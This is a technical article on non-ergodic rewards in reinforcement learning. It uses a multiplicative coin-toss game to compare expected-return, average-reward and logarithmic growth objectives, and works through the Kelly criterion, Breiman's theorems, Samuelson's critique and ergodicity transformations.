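# Optimising the single long run: growth-rate and risk-sensitive objectives when rewards are non-ergodic

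## Why the average over many runs can mislead a single agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, which scores the result. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the sum of the rewards it collects in one run is the return. Chance plays a part in most environments, so one policy can produce many different returns, and training needs a single number by which to compare policies. The standard choice is the expected return: the average of the return over infinitely many runs of the same policy. If r_t is the reward at step t and a run lasts T steps (the horizon), training searches for the policy that maximises

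E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T],

where E stands for that average.

Economists, control theorists and machine-learning researchers have proposed other objectives. Some maximise the long-run growth rate of a single run. Others are risk-sensitive, meaning they depend on the spread or tails of the return as well as its mean. They are of interest when the average over runs is a poor guide to any one run. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car. A policy can have a high average return because half of its journeys arrive very fast, but the average is of no use to the passenger because the other half crash.

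Roughly speaking, a process is ergodic when the average over many copies of it matches the average of one copy over time. The question of when the two match dates from nineteenth-century statistical mechanics, as Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) point out in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*. A simple betting game shows how far the two averages can differ when a process is not ergodic.

### A game with a 5% edge

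An agent starts with wealth W_0 and each round bets a fraction F of its current wealth on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails removes 40% of it. The reward in each round is the change in wealth, so the return, including W_0, is the final wealth W_T.

Each round the stake gains 5% on average (half of 50% minus half of 40%), which gives an expected wealth of

E[W_T] = W_0 × (1 + 0.05F)^T.

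Expected wealth increases with F, the fraction staked, whatever the horizon. An agent that maximises expected return should therefore stake everything every time, which makes its expected wealth grow by a factor of 1.05 per round.

In a single run of that policy, each head multiplies wealth by 1.5 and each tail by 0.6. About half the tosses in a long run are heads, so wealth typically changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round. Typical wealth therefore shrinks by about 5% a round, even though expected wealth grows by about 5%.

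The average and most individual runs already differ after two rounds. From a starting wealth of 1, there are four equally likely outcomes: 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36. Their average is 1.1025, exactly 1.05 squared, but only one of the four ends ahead. The share of runs that are ahead fluctuates at first, from one half after three rounds to 5 in 16 after four and back to one half after five. Over a long run it falls, because a run ends ahead only if more than about 55.7% of its tosses are heads, and the share of heads approaches 50%. The chance of being ahead is about 14% after 100 rounds and roughly 1 in 7,000 after 1,000.

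After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 131 times the starting sum, while the median run has kept about 0.5% of that sum. The average is correct, but it mostly reflects a few very lucky runs. More than half of the expected wealth comes from runs with at least 71 heads in 100 tosses, and only about one run in 62,000 has that many.

The expected value can mislead an agent that has to live off its own results, but it can be the right number for one that shares resources. Peters and Gell-Mann grant that it can be relevant to a member of a large group that does so, and in this game the group need not be large for its wealth to grow. Suppose several agents each toss their own coin, stake everything, then pool their wealth and split it evenly after every round. With two agents, the pooled wealth still shrinks by about 0.2% a round over the long run. With three, it grows by about 1.6% a round,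 and as the group gets larger, the growth rate approaches the expected 5%.

Learning algorithms can run into this problem even though they estimate the expectation from a finite number of runs, which could easily miss the rare large gains that make heavy staking look good. Baumann and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They let the agent choose F, trained it for 100,000 episodes with default settings, and then ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each from a starting wealth of 100. The median final wealth was 0.00025, while the mean was 115.

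That median amounts to a loss of about 1.3% a round, which is what a constant stake of about 69% would typically produce. So the agent did not learn to stake everything, but it staked far more than the one quarter that gives the best long-run growth. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to the few training episodes with enormous returns, which led the algorithm to assign high values to risky policies. They also ran the same trained policy a million times, and the mean rose to about 48,000. A constant stake of 69% has an expected wealth on the order of 10^16 after 1,000 rounds. If the learned policy is similar, the mean over even a million runs is far below the expected value that training is supposed to maximise.

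### Ergodic rewards

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a tutorial on the subject, define the property for rewards in a strict and a relaxed form. Both compare two averages. The ensemble average fixes a step t and averages the reward r_t over infinitely many runs, which gives E[r_t]. The time average fixes one run and averages its rewards over ever more steps:

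lim (1/T) × (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T) as T grows without limit.

Rewards are ergodic if, for every step t, the ensemble average equals the time average along almost every run (all runs except a set with probability zero). This is demanding because the averages must match from the first step. Rewards are asymptotically ergodic if the ensemble average approaches the time average as t grows.

Suppose a machine earns 6 in each step in which it works and nothing when it is broken. A working machine breaks with probability 0.1 per step, and a broken one starts working again with probability 0.5. Over a long run it works five sixths of the time, so the time average is 5. If every run starts with a working machine, the expected reward is 6 in the first step, 5.4 in the second and 5.16 in the third, and it keeps falling towards 5. The rewards are therefore asymptotically ergodic but not strictly ergodic.

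The coin toss with everything staked fails both definitions. From a starting wealth of 1, the expected reward in round t is 0.05 × 1.05^(t−1), which grows without limit. The time average along a run is (W_T − W_0)/T, which almost surely goes to zero because W_T does. *Beyond expected value* (2025), which builds the growth rate into a learning algorithm, also describes non-ergodic rewards by contrasting the expected reward with the time average.

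An agent can go broke in this game and still have a time average of zero. Its wealth cannot fall below zero, so it can lose at most its starting sum, and that loss divided by ever more rounds tends to zero. An agent that never bets also has a time average of zero, so the time average of the raw rewards does not distinguish between the two.

The growth rate along a run does distinguish the two agents. It is the limit of (1/T) × log(W_T/W_0), the average change per round in the logarithm of wealth. For the agent that stakes everything it is half the logarithm of 0.9, about −0.053 per round, and for the agent that never bets it is zero. The growth rate and the average reward differ because the rewards compound. A reward of 0.5 is a 50% gain for an agent with wealth 1 and a 0.05% gain for an agent with wealth 1,000. Averaging raw rewards ignores this difference, whereas the change in log wealth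 depends only on the percentage change.

Which quantity is ergodic thus depends on how the gamble repeats, not on the coin. Peters and Gell-Mann applied one sequence of tosses to two versions of the game. In the multiplicative version, described above, gains and losses scale with current wealth. In the additive version, heads always adds 50 cents and tails always takes 40 cents, regardless of the player's wealth. Under additive repetition, the average gain per round converges to the expected value of 5 cents along almost every run, and an agent that follows the expected value does well over time. Peters and Gell-Mann consider the additive version less realistic, since it gives a millionaire and a pauper the same chance of gaining $10,000.

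### A running total is not its average

Even under additive repetition, wealth is not ergodic, although its changes are. Baumann and colleagues (2023) confuse the two at one point. They consider a process that moves between two states with probability one half and pays +1 in one state and −1 in the other, with an expected reward of zero in every step. They conclude that the rewards are not ergodic because the return over an infinite horizon has unbounded variance.

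The variance of the total reward does grow without limit, but it does not follow that the rewards are non-ergodic, because the paper's own definition of ergodicity concerns the total divided by T. The total of T independent rewards of ±1 has variance T, so the average has variance T/T² = 1/T, which shrinks to zero. After 10,000 steps, the total is typically about 100 away from zero and the average about 0.01 away. By the strong law of large numbers, the running average of independent draws from one distribution converges to their mean with probability one. The rewards are therefore ergodic, since their time average equals the expected reward of zero along almost every run.

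The paper's coin-toss results don't depend on this example, but the slip matters to anyone deciding which problems need a new objective. Growing variance can't be enough to make rewards non-ergodic, because the variance of the return grows with the horizon in almost every task, and most tasks don't need a new objective.

### Ergodic chains and ergodic rewards

Reinforcement-learning researchers used the word "ergodic" long before this debate, to describe a property of the environment rather than the rewards. They usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Under a fixed policy, the states form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. An ergodic chain is irreducible (it can get from any state to any other) and aperiodic (its returns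 to a state are not confined to a fixed cycle). *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), a paper on decision processes with constraints, gives the usual extension to a whole MDP, which is ergodic if every stationary policy (one that does not change over time) induces such a chain.

The 2026 tutorial proves two theorems that connect chains to rewards. Both assume finitely many states, constant transition probabilities, and a reward determined by each transition.

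An irreducible, aperiodic Markov chain produces ergodic rewards if it starts in its stationary distribution. Under this distribution, the probability of being in each state stays the same from one step to the next, so the expected reward has the same value, ρ, at every step. By the law of large numbers for Markov chains, the time average of the rewards along almost every run is also ρ.

The other theorem drops the special start and relaxes irreducibility. It requires the chain to be aperiodic and unichain, meaning that it has a single recurrent class, a set of states that the process eventually enters, never leaves and keeps revisiting. The distribution over states then converges geometrically to the stationary one from any start, so the expected reward converges to ρ, which is also the time average. The rewards are therefore asymptotically ergodic, as with the machine above. Without aperiodicity,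 the expected reward may not converge. For example, if a process always starts in state A and alternates between A (reward 1) and B (reward 0), its expected reward alternates between 1 and 0, while its time average is one half.

These conditions are sufficient and not necessary. An environment that pays +1 in every step has ergodic rewards however its states are connected.

The theorems do not apply to the coin toss, whether or not wealth is part of the state. If the game is modelled as a chain with a single state, "at the table", the chain is trivially ergodic, but the reward depends on accumulated wealth, which is not part of the state, so the assumption about rewards fails. In their tutorial, Baumann and colleagues consider making wealth the state. The reward is then a function of the transition, but wealth takes infinitely many values and never settles into a stationary distribution.

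### How ergodicity fails

Compounding makes the coin toss non-ergodic, and the tutorial points to biology and chemistry as fields where multiplicative growth is common. It also says that rewards are generally non-ergodic when they depend on earlier rewards, which is too broad. For example, if each reward equals half the previous one plus independent noise from a fixed distribution, it depends on past rewards, but the effect of any one shock fades and the two averages eventually agree. The problem comes from dependence that accumulates, as it does when every reward is a percentage of everything earned so far.

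State distributions can also drift. A controller that keeps the water in a tank near a set level will settle into a stable pattern, but a robot rewarded for covering as much distance as possible will not. The transition probabilities may themselves change, as continual learning assumes, and in multi-agent settings each agent's environment shifts because the other agents are still learning. Drift can make the average misleading only if it affects the rewards. If a robot covers about a metre per step, for example, its position drifts indefinitely, but its reward per step is still ergodic.

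Averages can also mislead when there are absorbing states, which an agent cannot leave. The tutorial opens with a delivery robot that has a 1% chance of destruction on each trip through a crowd. An absorbing state makes the chain reducible, so strict ergodicity is no longer guaranteed. But if destruction is certain in the long run, the chain still has a single recurrent class, the destroyed state. The unichain theorem therefore still applies, and the ensemble average and the time average both go to zero. In that case, it is the average over one trip or a short horizon that misleads. The two long-run averages differ when the chain has several recurrent classes and chance decides which one the agent ends up in.

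The ensemble average can also mislead when an agent cannot move freely between regions of the state space. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) describes environments with regions that the agent cannot re-enter after leaving, or cannot leave after entering, such as the bottom of a slope too steep to climb. Suppose an agent is equally likely to end up in either of two regions it cannot leave, one that gives a reward of 1 per step and one that gives nothing. The ensemble average is one half per step, but each run gets either 1 or 0.

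The tutorial lists measuring how non-ergodic a task is among its open problems. Without an accepted measure, it is hard to say how many standard benchmarks are seriously affected.

### Why average-reward reinforcement learning does not repair the coin toss

An established branch of the field already optimises long-run averages, and it looks like the natural remedy. Average-reward reinforcement learning suits systems that run continually without resets. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, cite applications in airline revenue management, mobile health and recommender systems. The quantity it maximises, the gain of a policy, is

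lim (1/T) × E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T] as T grows without limit.

This is very nearly the time average, except that it includes the expectation E. The survey *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that the gain is a limit of averages of the *expected* total reward. Averaging over runs therefore removes the randomness before T goes to infinity.

For many problems the order of averaging makes no difference. In a finite environment where the policy's chain is unichain, the gain equals the time average along almost every run. Cavazos-Cadena, Montes-de-Oca and Sladký (2015), in *Sample-Path Optimal Stationary Policies in Stable Markov Decision Chains*, study when this extends to infinitely many states. They regard the expected criterion as appropriate for a controller that repeats the same experiment many times under similar conditions, but not for a single trial. For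 that case they use a stricter standard: the average of the observed rewards must converge to the best possible value with probability one, and no other policy may exceed that value along its own runs. They prove that the policy obtained from the usual optimality equation meets this standard if the process is stable enough. Among other things, the process must return to some chosen state with certainty under every policy, and wealth in the coin toss has no such state.

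Whether a constraint applies to the average over runs or to individual runs can change which policies are acceptable. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares a limit on expected average cost with a limit that the average cost must respect in almost every run. The two are equivalent for certain classes of problem, but for many others they lead to different feasible and optimal policies.

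In the coin toss the expected reward per round over a horizon of T, from a starting wealth of 1, is

((1 + 0.05F)^T − 1) / T.

At any finite horizon, this expression is largest at F = 1, which is why Baumann and colleagues say in the tutorial that average-reward learning would lead an agent to stake everything. As the horizon goes to infinity, the expression also goes to infinity for every positive F, so the criterion cannot be used to distinguish a cautious stake from a ruinous one. Discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight, does not help either, because the expected reward in every round increases with F.

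A few values of F show that, with raw rewards, it is not enough to reverse the order and take the time limit along one run before any expectation.

| Fraction staked | Expected reward per round, long-run limit | Raw reward per round along one run | Growth rate along one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | infinite | infinite | +0.006 |
| 0.75 | infinite | 0 | −0.019 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | −0.053 |

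Taking the time limit first is a partial improvement, because heavy stakes no longer score infinity. But it gives every stake above one half the same score as not playing, and every stake between zero and one half an infinite score. Only the growth rate ranks the four policies sensibly.

The coin toss therefore needs a different reward as well as attention to the single run. If the agent receives the change in log wealth instead of the change in wealth, its rewards under any fixed stake are independent draws from one distribution, so the strong law applies to them as it does to the ±1 game. Taking the expectation before or after the time limit then gives the same result, shown in the last column of the table, and an ordinary algorithm that maximises an expected value can be used.

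## Staking a fraction of wealth: the logarithmic objective

An agent that receives the change in log wealth as its reward has one thing to choose in the coin toss, the fraction F. Heads multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5F and tails by 1 − 0.4F, so the expected reward per round is

g(F) = ½ log(1 + 0.5F) + ½ log(1 − 0.4F) = ½ log(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

The logarithm is increasing, so the best F maximises the expression in the last bracket. The derivative of that expression, 0.1 − 0.4F, is zero at F = 0.25, where the expression equals 1.0125. Growth is then ½ log 1.0125, or about 0.62% a round, and typical wealth doubles roughly every 112 rounds. This value of F is the game's Kelly fraction, the share of wealth that maximises long-run growth when the agent stakes it every round.

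At F = 0.5 the expression is exactly 1 and growth is zero. Heads multiplies wealth by 1.25 and tails by 0.8, so one of each returns wealth to its starting value, although expected wealth still rises by 2.5% a round. With any larger stake, up to and including F = 1, wealth shrinks towards zero in almost every run. The expression is symmetric around its peak, so stakes of 10% and 40% both give growth of about 0.4% a round, but wealth swings about four times as much at 40%.

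### Why the logarithm

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found the rule while looking for a new meaning for Claude Shannon's measure of how much information a noisy channel carries. He imagined a gambler whose private wire delivers baseball results before betting closes but is sometimes wrong. If the wire is right with probability q and bets pay even money, the gambler's capital grows fastest when he stakes a fraction 2q − 1 of it each time, which is 20% for a wire that is right 60% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, this growth rate equals Shannon's transmission rate.

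The argument rests on the law of large numbers. If m_t is the factor by which round t multiplies wealth, then

log W_T = log W_0 + log m_1 + log m_2 + … + log m_T.

Under a fixed stake, the average of log m_t therefore converges to E[log m] along almost every run, so the stake that maximises expected log wealth also maximises the growth rate of almost every run. If one bettor's stake has a higher g than another's, the ratio of the first bettor's wealth to the second's grows exponentially, and the first bettor eventually gets ahead and stays ahead.

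Kelly insisted that he used the logarithm because gains in log wealth add up over repeated bets when winnings are reinvested, not because of how much the gambler values money. A gambler who could bet only one dollar a week and could not reinvest his winnings should instead maximise the expected gain on each bet.

He also acknowledged that his proof covers only rivals who divide their money the same way every time, and that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values ending up rich or broke.

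### What Breiman proved

Five years later, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman extended the comparison to every strategy, including those that change stakes in response to past results. He assumed independent plays of the same game, with finitely many outcomes and fixed payoffs. The coin toss fits these assumptions, because staking F is the same as betting 0.4F on heads at odds of 5 to 4.

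Let W*_T be the wealth of a bettor who maximises expected log wealth at every play, and W_T the wealth of any rival. The ratio W_T/W*_T converges almost surely to a finite limit, whose expected value is at most 1. If the rival never makes a bet that could wipe it out, this limit is zero in exactly the runs where the rival's shortfalls in expected log growth sum to infinity. In the coin toss, the limit is therefore zero for a rival that always stakes 20%, but positive for one that deviates for 50 rounds and then switches to 25%. These results hold whether or not the game is favourable.

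For favourable games, Breiman also studied how long a bettor takes to reach a target wealth. As the target rises, the log bettor's expected time becomes shorter than that of any essentially different strategy. For small targets, the log bettor is slower by at most a fixed number of plays. The proof requires that the possible values of log m are not all multiples of one number. In the coin toss, log 1.125 and log 0.9 meet this condition. Multiplying wealth by 100 takes roughly 750 rounds on average at the Kelly fraction and roughly 990 at half of it.

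In the coin toss, the expected value of W_T/W*_T is exactly 1 for every fixed stake and every finite T, even for an agent that stakes everything. This is because the ratios after heads and tails, (1 + 0.5F)/1.125 and (1 − 0.4F)/0.9, average 1 for any F. Yet for every fixed stake other than 25%, W_T/W*_T goes to zero in almost every run as T grows. As with expected wealth, a few lucky runs keep the average at 1.

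In his last theorem, Breiman worked out how to maximise the chance of reaching a target within n tosses of an even-money coin that favours the bettor. The best strategy steers wealth towards certain levels and does not depend on how strongly the coin favours the bettor. It differs from Kelly's, but as n grows, the gap between the two strategies' chances of success shrinks to zero, uniformly over all targets. Breiman could not find the strategy that reaches a fixed target in the shortest expected time, but he conjectured that it follows Kelly up to some threshold and then bets just enough to hit the target.

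### From bets to decision processes

Breiman's bettor faces the same game every time. Later results cover changing returns, provided the returns are stationary and ergodic. The best strategy then maximises the expected logarithm given everything seen so far, according to *Learning zero-cost portfolio selection with pattern matching*. A reinforcement-learning agent can also affect which gambles it faces next, so modelling its problem requires an MDP.

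Suppose an MDP has finitely many states and actions (stakes rounded to whole percentages, for instance), and moving from state s to state s′ under action a multiplies wealth by a positive factor m(s, a, s′) that does not depend on wealth. Then log(W_T/W_0) is the sum of log m over the T steps, which is the return in an ordinary MDP with reward log m. The state need not include wealth, since wealth affects neither the transitions nor these rewards. The growth-optimal policy is therefore the solution of an average-reward MDP.

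Suppose the MDP is weakly communicating. This means that there is a set of states within which some policy leads from any state to any other, and that the agent eventually leaves all other states for good whatever it does. The best growth rate ρ is then the same from every starting state, and there are values v(s) such that

ρ + v(s) = max over a of E[log m(s, a, s′) + v(s′)].

A policy that always picks a maximising action grows wealth at rate ρ along almost every run, and no policy does better, even if its actions depend on current wealth. Under any policy, the equation implies that log m(s, a, s′) + v(s′) − v(s) − ρ has expected value at most zero at each step, given the past. This quantity is also bounded, so by the strong law for martingales its long-run average is at most zero along almost every run. In the sum over T steps, all the v terms cancel except the first and the last, which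 vanish after division by T as T grows. The growth rate is therefore at most ρ. For the maximising policy, the expected value is exactly zero at every step, so the growth rate equals ρ.

The usual algorithms apply unchanged. Wan and colleagues proved that average-reward Q-learning converges in weakly communicating MDPs, and their theorem holds whether the reward is a sum of money or the logarithm of the factor by which wealth is multiplied. The theorem assumes a finite table of values, so it doesn't guarantee convergence with neural networks.

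If actions have no effect on the next state, the v terms are the same for every action, and the policy simply maximises expected log m in each state, as Kelly's gambler does. Otherwise, the policy must also account for how each action affects later growth. Suppose the casino makes anyone who stakes more than 10% sit out the next round. Staking 25% then earns 0.62% every other round, or 0.31% a round, while staking 10% every time earns 0.40%. The growth-optimal policy stakes 10%, because the value of the next state includes the growth missed by sitting out.

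An algorithm with the right objective may still fail to find the best policy. Baumann and colleagues trained PPO on the coin toss again, with the change in log wealth as the reward. In the same test as before, with a starting wealth of 100, the learned policy had a median final wealth of 5,645 and a mean of 15,883. This is far better than the result of training on raw rewards, but a constant stake of 25% has a median of about 49,800. Both the median and the mean of the learned policy fit a stake of about 10%. In some training runs, the agent got stuck at F = 0. Noise may be part of the reason, since the standard deviation of the log reward at the Kelly fraction is about 18 times its mean.

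### Zero factors and factors that depend on wealth

If a transition has m = 0, its reward is log 0, or minus infinity. Any action with a nonzero probability of leading to that transition then has an expected reward of minus infinity, however small the probability. The agent can sometimes avoid such actions. For example, if tails took the whole stake, ruling out F = 1 would be enough. But if every action carries some risk of total loss, every policy scores minus infinity, whether the risk is one in a million or one in a hundred.

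Replacing zero with a small positive number ε makes the rewards finite, but the choice of ε determines how much risk is acceptable. Suppose each round of play adds a 0.1% chance of losing everything. Staking 25% scores better than not playing if ε = 0.01, but worse if ε = 0.001.

The reduction also fails if the factor depends on wealth, as it does with fixed costs, minimum stakes or a table limit. Wealth must then be part of the state, which makes the state space infinite, and the guarantees above no longer apply. The growth rate may also fail to distinguish between policies. If the casino caps stakes at 100, a rich agent gains at most 5 a round on average, so its wealth grows linearly and its growth rate tends to zero. The growth rate of a rich agent that stakes only 10 also tends to zero, even though its average raw reward is a tenth as large.

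### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1971) granted that the log strategy makes it "virtually certain" that a bettor will end a long sequence with more wealth. He denied that the strategy is therefore optimal for any finite number of periods, or even approximately optimal for a very large number. Samuelson judged strategies by expected utility. A utility function assigns each level of final wealth a number for how much the person values it, and the best strategy has the highest average of that number.

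His counterexample is a person whose utility is proportional to W^γ/γ, where γ is any number other than zero. He showed that, for this person, the log strategy is worse than the optimal strategy at every horizon and never becomes a good approximation to it.

If γ = ½ in the coin toss, utility is proportional to the square root of wealth, and the best stake is 50% at every horizon, even though long-run growth at that stake is zero. This bettor values a 50% stake as much as a certain gain of 1.25% a round, and a 25% stake as much as a certain 0.94%. The difference compounds, so over 1,000 rounds, being forced to stake 25% instead of 50% is as bad for this bettor as giving up about 95% of a sure sum. Yet if one person stakes 25% and another stakes 50% on the same 1,000 tosses, the one who stakes 25% finishes richer about 96% of the time. In the other 4% of cases, the one who stakes 50% can be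 so much richer that the 50% stake has the higher average utility.

In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), Samuelson again concedes that the log bettor will beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", where N is the number of plays. He does not see this as a reason to give up his own tastes for risk. According to Ross (1999), the objection is that convergence in probability is too weak to support a claim about how people should behave. Convergence with probability one is also too weak, because expected utility at a fixed date still includes the rare runs in which the log bettor falls behind.

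Samuelson also considered utility that is bounded above and finite at zero wealth. No constant stake is optimal for such a utility, and the best strategy usually takes more risk than the log bettor at low wealth and less at high wealth. Breiman's deadline problem is of this type, with utility 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it. The log strategy comes close to the optimum in that problem over many tosses, so the claim that it is never a good approximation holds for the power functions but not for every utility.

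### The defenders' reply

Ziemba (2016) concedes most of this in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*. He calls the objections theoretically correct and says nobody claimed the log strategy maximised other utility functions. He also agrees that a Kelly bettor can lose heavily over any finite horizon.

The more substantial replies he cites come from Harry Markowitz and David Luenberger. Markowitz points out that, with probability one, the log bettor eventually gets ahead of a given constant-mix rival and stays ahead. He thinks it fair to call this doing better in the long run. He also shows that the dispute depends on an assumption about utility. If the utility of final wealth stays the same as the game gets longer, Samuelson is right. If the bettor instead has a fixed utility for the growth rate achieved, the log strategy is asymptotically optimal.

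Over T rounds, a run's growth rate typically differs from g(F) by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T. If utility depends on the growth rate, the effect of this difference eventually becomes negligible, so any continuous, increasing function of the growth rate ranks constant stakes by g. But final wealth is W_0 multiplied by the exponential of T times the growth rate. The same difference therefore changes final wealth by a factor that grows with T, so luck still matters to someone who cares about final wealth, however long the game is.

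Luenberger defines preferences over infinite sequences of wealth that stay the same when finitely many terms change. This leads either to maximising expected log wealth or to a trade-off between the mean and variance of log wealth, so it doesn't single out the Kelly fraction. Ziemba accepts the result as an answer to Merton and Samuelson's objection that the limit of expected utilities is not itself an expected utility. He adds, however, that it has little to do with most applications, which last a long but finite time. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* warns that the wait for superior performance may be considerable when investments are risky.

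Samuelson showed that a theorem about almost every run does not determine how someone should bet if they care about wealth at a fixed date and their utility is not logarithmic. Defenders of the logarithmic objective showed that it follows from compounding, whatever the bettor's taste for risk, if the aim is growth along one open-ended run. These results are compatible because they concern different aims. The designer of a learning agent has to decide which aim applies, and that decision does not follow from either set of theorems.

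Practical success is weaker evidence. Ziemba argues that George Soros and Warren Buffett invest like Kelly bettors, since their portfolios are concentrated and volatile and have grown a great deal, but he admits that there is no direct proof. A list of successful investors also leaves out those who staked just as heavily and failed.

### Drawdowns, wrong odds and smaller stakes

Even an agent that cares only about growth must accept the risk of large falls in wealth if it stakes the Kelly fraction. At F = 0.25, heads multiplies 1/W by 8/9 and tails multiplies it by 10/9. These factors average 1, so the expected value of 1/W never changes. Suppose an agent starts with a wealth of 1 and stops as soon as its wealth falls to some level x < 1 or below. When it stops, 1/W is between 1/x and 1/(0.9x). In runs where it never stops, 1/W goes to zero. The chance of ever falling to x or below must therefore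 be between 0.9x and x.

An agent that stakes the Kelly fraction has a 45–50% chance of ever falling to half its starting wealth and a 9–10% chance of ever falling to a tenth. Over an endless run, it will fall to half its previous peak again and again. Staking half the Kelly fraction, or 12.5%, cuts the chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth to about 11–13% and the chance of falling to a tenth to about 0.1%, and keeps 75% of the full Kelly growth rate.

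Ziemba reports a simulation with the same pattern. A bettor starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets of five kinds, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. The chance of winning ranges from 57% at even odds to 19% at odds of 5 to 1. The Kelly stake is the 14% edge divided by the odds, so it ranges from 14% of wealth down to 2.8%. Over 1,000 trials, median final wealth was 17,269 under full Kelly staking and 8,043 under half Kelly. But the worst trial ended with 18 under full Kelly and 145 under half Kelly, and the bettor failed to finish ahead in 130 trials under full Kelly and 46 under half Kelly.

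A larger simulation of the same bets, with 2,000 trials, covered more staking levels:

| Share of the Kelly stake | Lowest final wealth | Mean final wealth | Trials ending above 1,000 | Trials ending above 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 524,195 | 1,752 | 479 |
| 0.75 | 56 | 70,991 | 1,855 | 284 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 19,005 | 1,930 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 513 | 4,339 | 1,957 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 587 | 2,072 | 1,978 | 0 |

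Smaller stakes protect against ruinous trials but give up almost all of the very large gains.

These calculations assume that the agent knows the odds. If heads in the coin toss has probability p, the Kelly fraction is 4.5p − 2, so an error of one percentage point in p moves the stake by 4.5 points. Suppose p is really 50%. An agent that believes it is 55% stakes 47.5% of its wealth, and its growth falls from 0.62% to 0.12% a round. An agent that believes p is 45% stakes 2.5% and also grows at 0.12%, but its wealth swings far less. An agent that believes p is 56% stakes 52%, and its typical wealth shrinks.

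Errors of this size are common in small samples. Suppose an agent watches 100 tosses of the fair coin and sets its stake from the share of heads. It has about a 14% chance of seeing 56 heads or more, and so of staking more than half its wealth. If it halves the stake that its estimate suggests, the chance of staking that much falls to less than 1 in 2,000.

Kelly bettors often stake less than the formula suggests for reasons like these. Thorp (2006) learned of Kelly's paper from Shannon in 1960, used the rule at blackjack and helped bring it to gamblers. Ziemba cites an example from Thorp's later work, in which the investor Mohnish Pabrai saw an 80% chance of doubling his money in a company, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of his wealth, but Pabrai invested 10%. Ziemba thinks a stake well below the formula's was appropriate, given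 other opportunities, possible errors in the probabilities and the risk of short-run losses. For Ziemba's own trades on a seasonal pattern in stock prices, the full Kelly stake was nearly 75% of initial wealth, and he and a colleague recommended a quarter of that stake.

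## Deriving the right transformation from known dynamics

The logarithm suits the coin toss because wealth compounds there, but wealth that grows in other ways may call for other functions. Peters and Gell-Mann proposed that an agent should maximise the expected change of some function of wealth, and that the dynamics of wealth, not the agent's taste for risk, should determine which function. In their view, a decision problem is defined by its payoffs, its probabilities and how the gamble repeats, which the agent can't choose.

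Economists usually infer a utility function from a person's choices. Peters and Gell-Mann call this circular, because the function is then used to predict those same choices. They derive the function from the dynamics instead. For their coin toss, it is linear in the additive version and logarithmic in the multiplicative version. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) extends this method to a much larger class of dynamics. Supporters and critics call the research programme "ergodicity economics".

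### From drift and volatility to a transformation

Peters and Adamou start with an agent choosing between two wealth processes. The agent should pick the one whose probability of being ahead of the other approaches one as time passes. To turn this criterion into a number the agent can maximise, they look for an increasing function h of wealth whose value grows at a steady rate. Because h is increasing, greater wealth always means a higher h.

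Suppose wealth changes continuously according to

dW = a(W) dt + b(W) dB.

The drift a(W) is the average change per unit of time when wealth is W, and the volatility b(W) scales the random shocks. B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over a period of length t has mean zero and variance t. Over a short time dt, wealth therefore changes by a(W) dt on average, with a standard deviation of b(W)√dt.

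In ordinary calculus the change in h would be h′(W) dW. Random shocks add a second term. A shock over a time dt has a size of about √dt, so its square is about as large as dt itself and does not become negligible beside the drift. Itô's rule, the chain rule for such processes, includes this term:

dh = [a h′ + ½ b² h″] dt + b h′ dB.

If h is an ergodicity transformation, its changes have the same mean and variance at every level of wealth. Both coefficients must then be constants, α and β:

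b h′ = β,

a h′ + ½ b² h″ = α.

The condition on the shocks gives h′ = β/b. Where shocks to wealth are large, h has to be flat, so that every shock to h has the same typical size. Differentiating gives h″ = −βb′/b². Substituting both into the condition on the drift gives

aβ/b − ½βb′ = α,

and therefore

a = (α/β) b + ½ b b′.

The drift must equal a constant times the volatility, plus half the product of the volatility and its slope. If it does, integrating β/b gives h. The average change in h per unit of time then converges to α along almost every run, and α is also the expected change per unit of time. An agent that maximises the expected change in h therefore maximises growth along a single run.

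### Additive, multiplicative and square-root dynamics

With additive dynamics, b is constant, so its slope is zero and the drift must also be constant. The transformation is then wealth itself.

Geometric Brownian motion, the standard textbook model of a share price, has a = μW and b = σW. The term ½b b′ is then ½σ²W, so every term in the condition is proportional to wealth, and the condition holds for any μ and σ. Setting β = σ gives h′ = 1/W, so h is the logarithm. The growth rate is α = μ − ½σ², so volatility lowers it without affecting expected wealth.

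The coin toss is close to this case. The return on the stake has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 45% per round, so staking a fraction F of wealth gives μ = 0.05F and σ = 0.45F. The growth rate is 0.05F − 0.101F², which peaks at 0.617% a round when F is 24.7%. The exact values for the discrete game are 0.62% and 25%.

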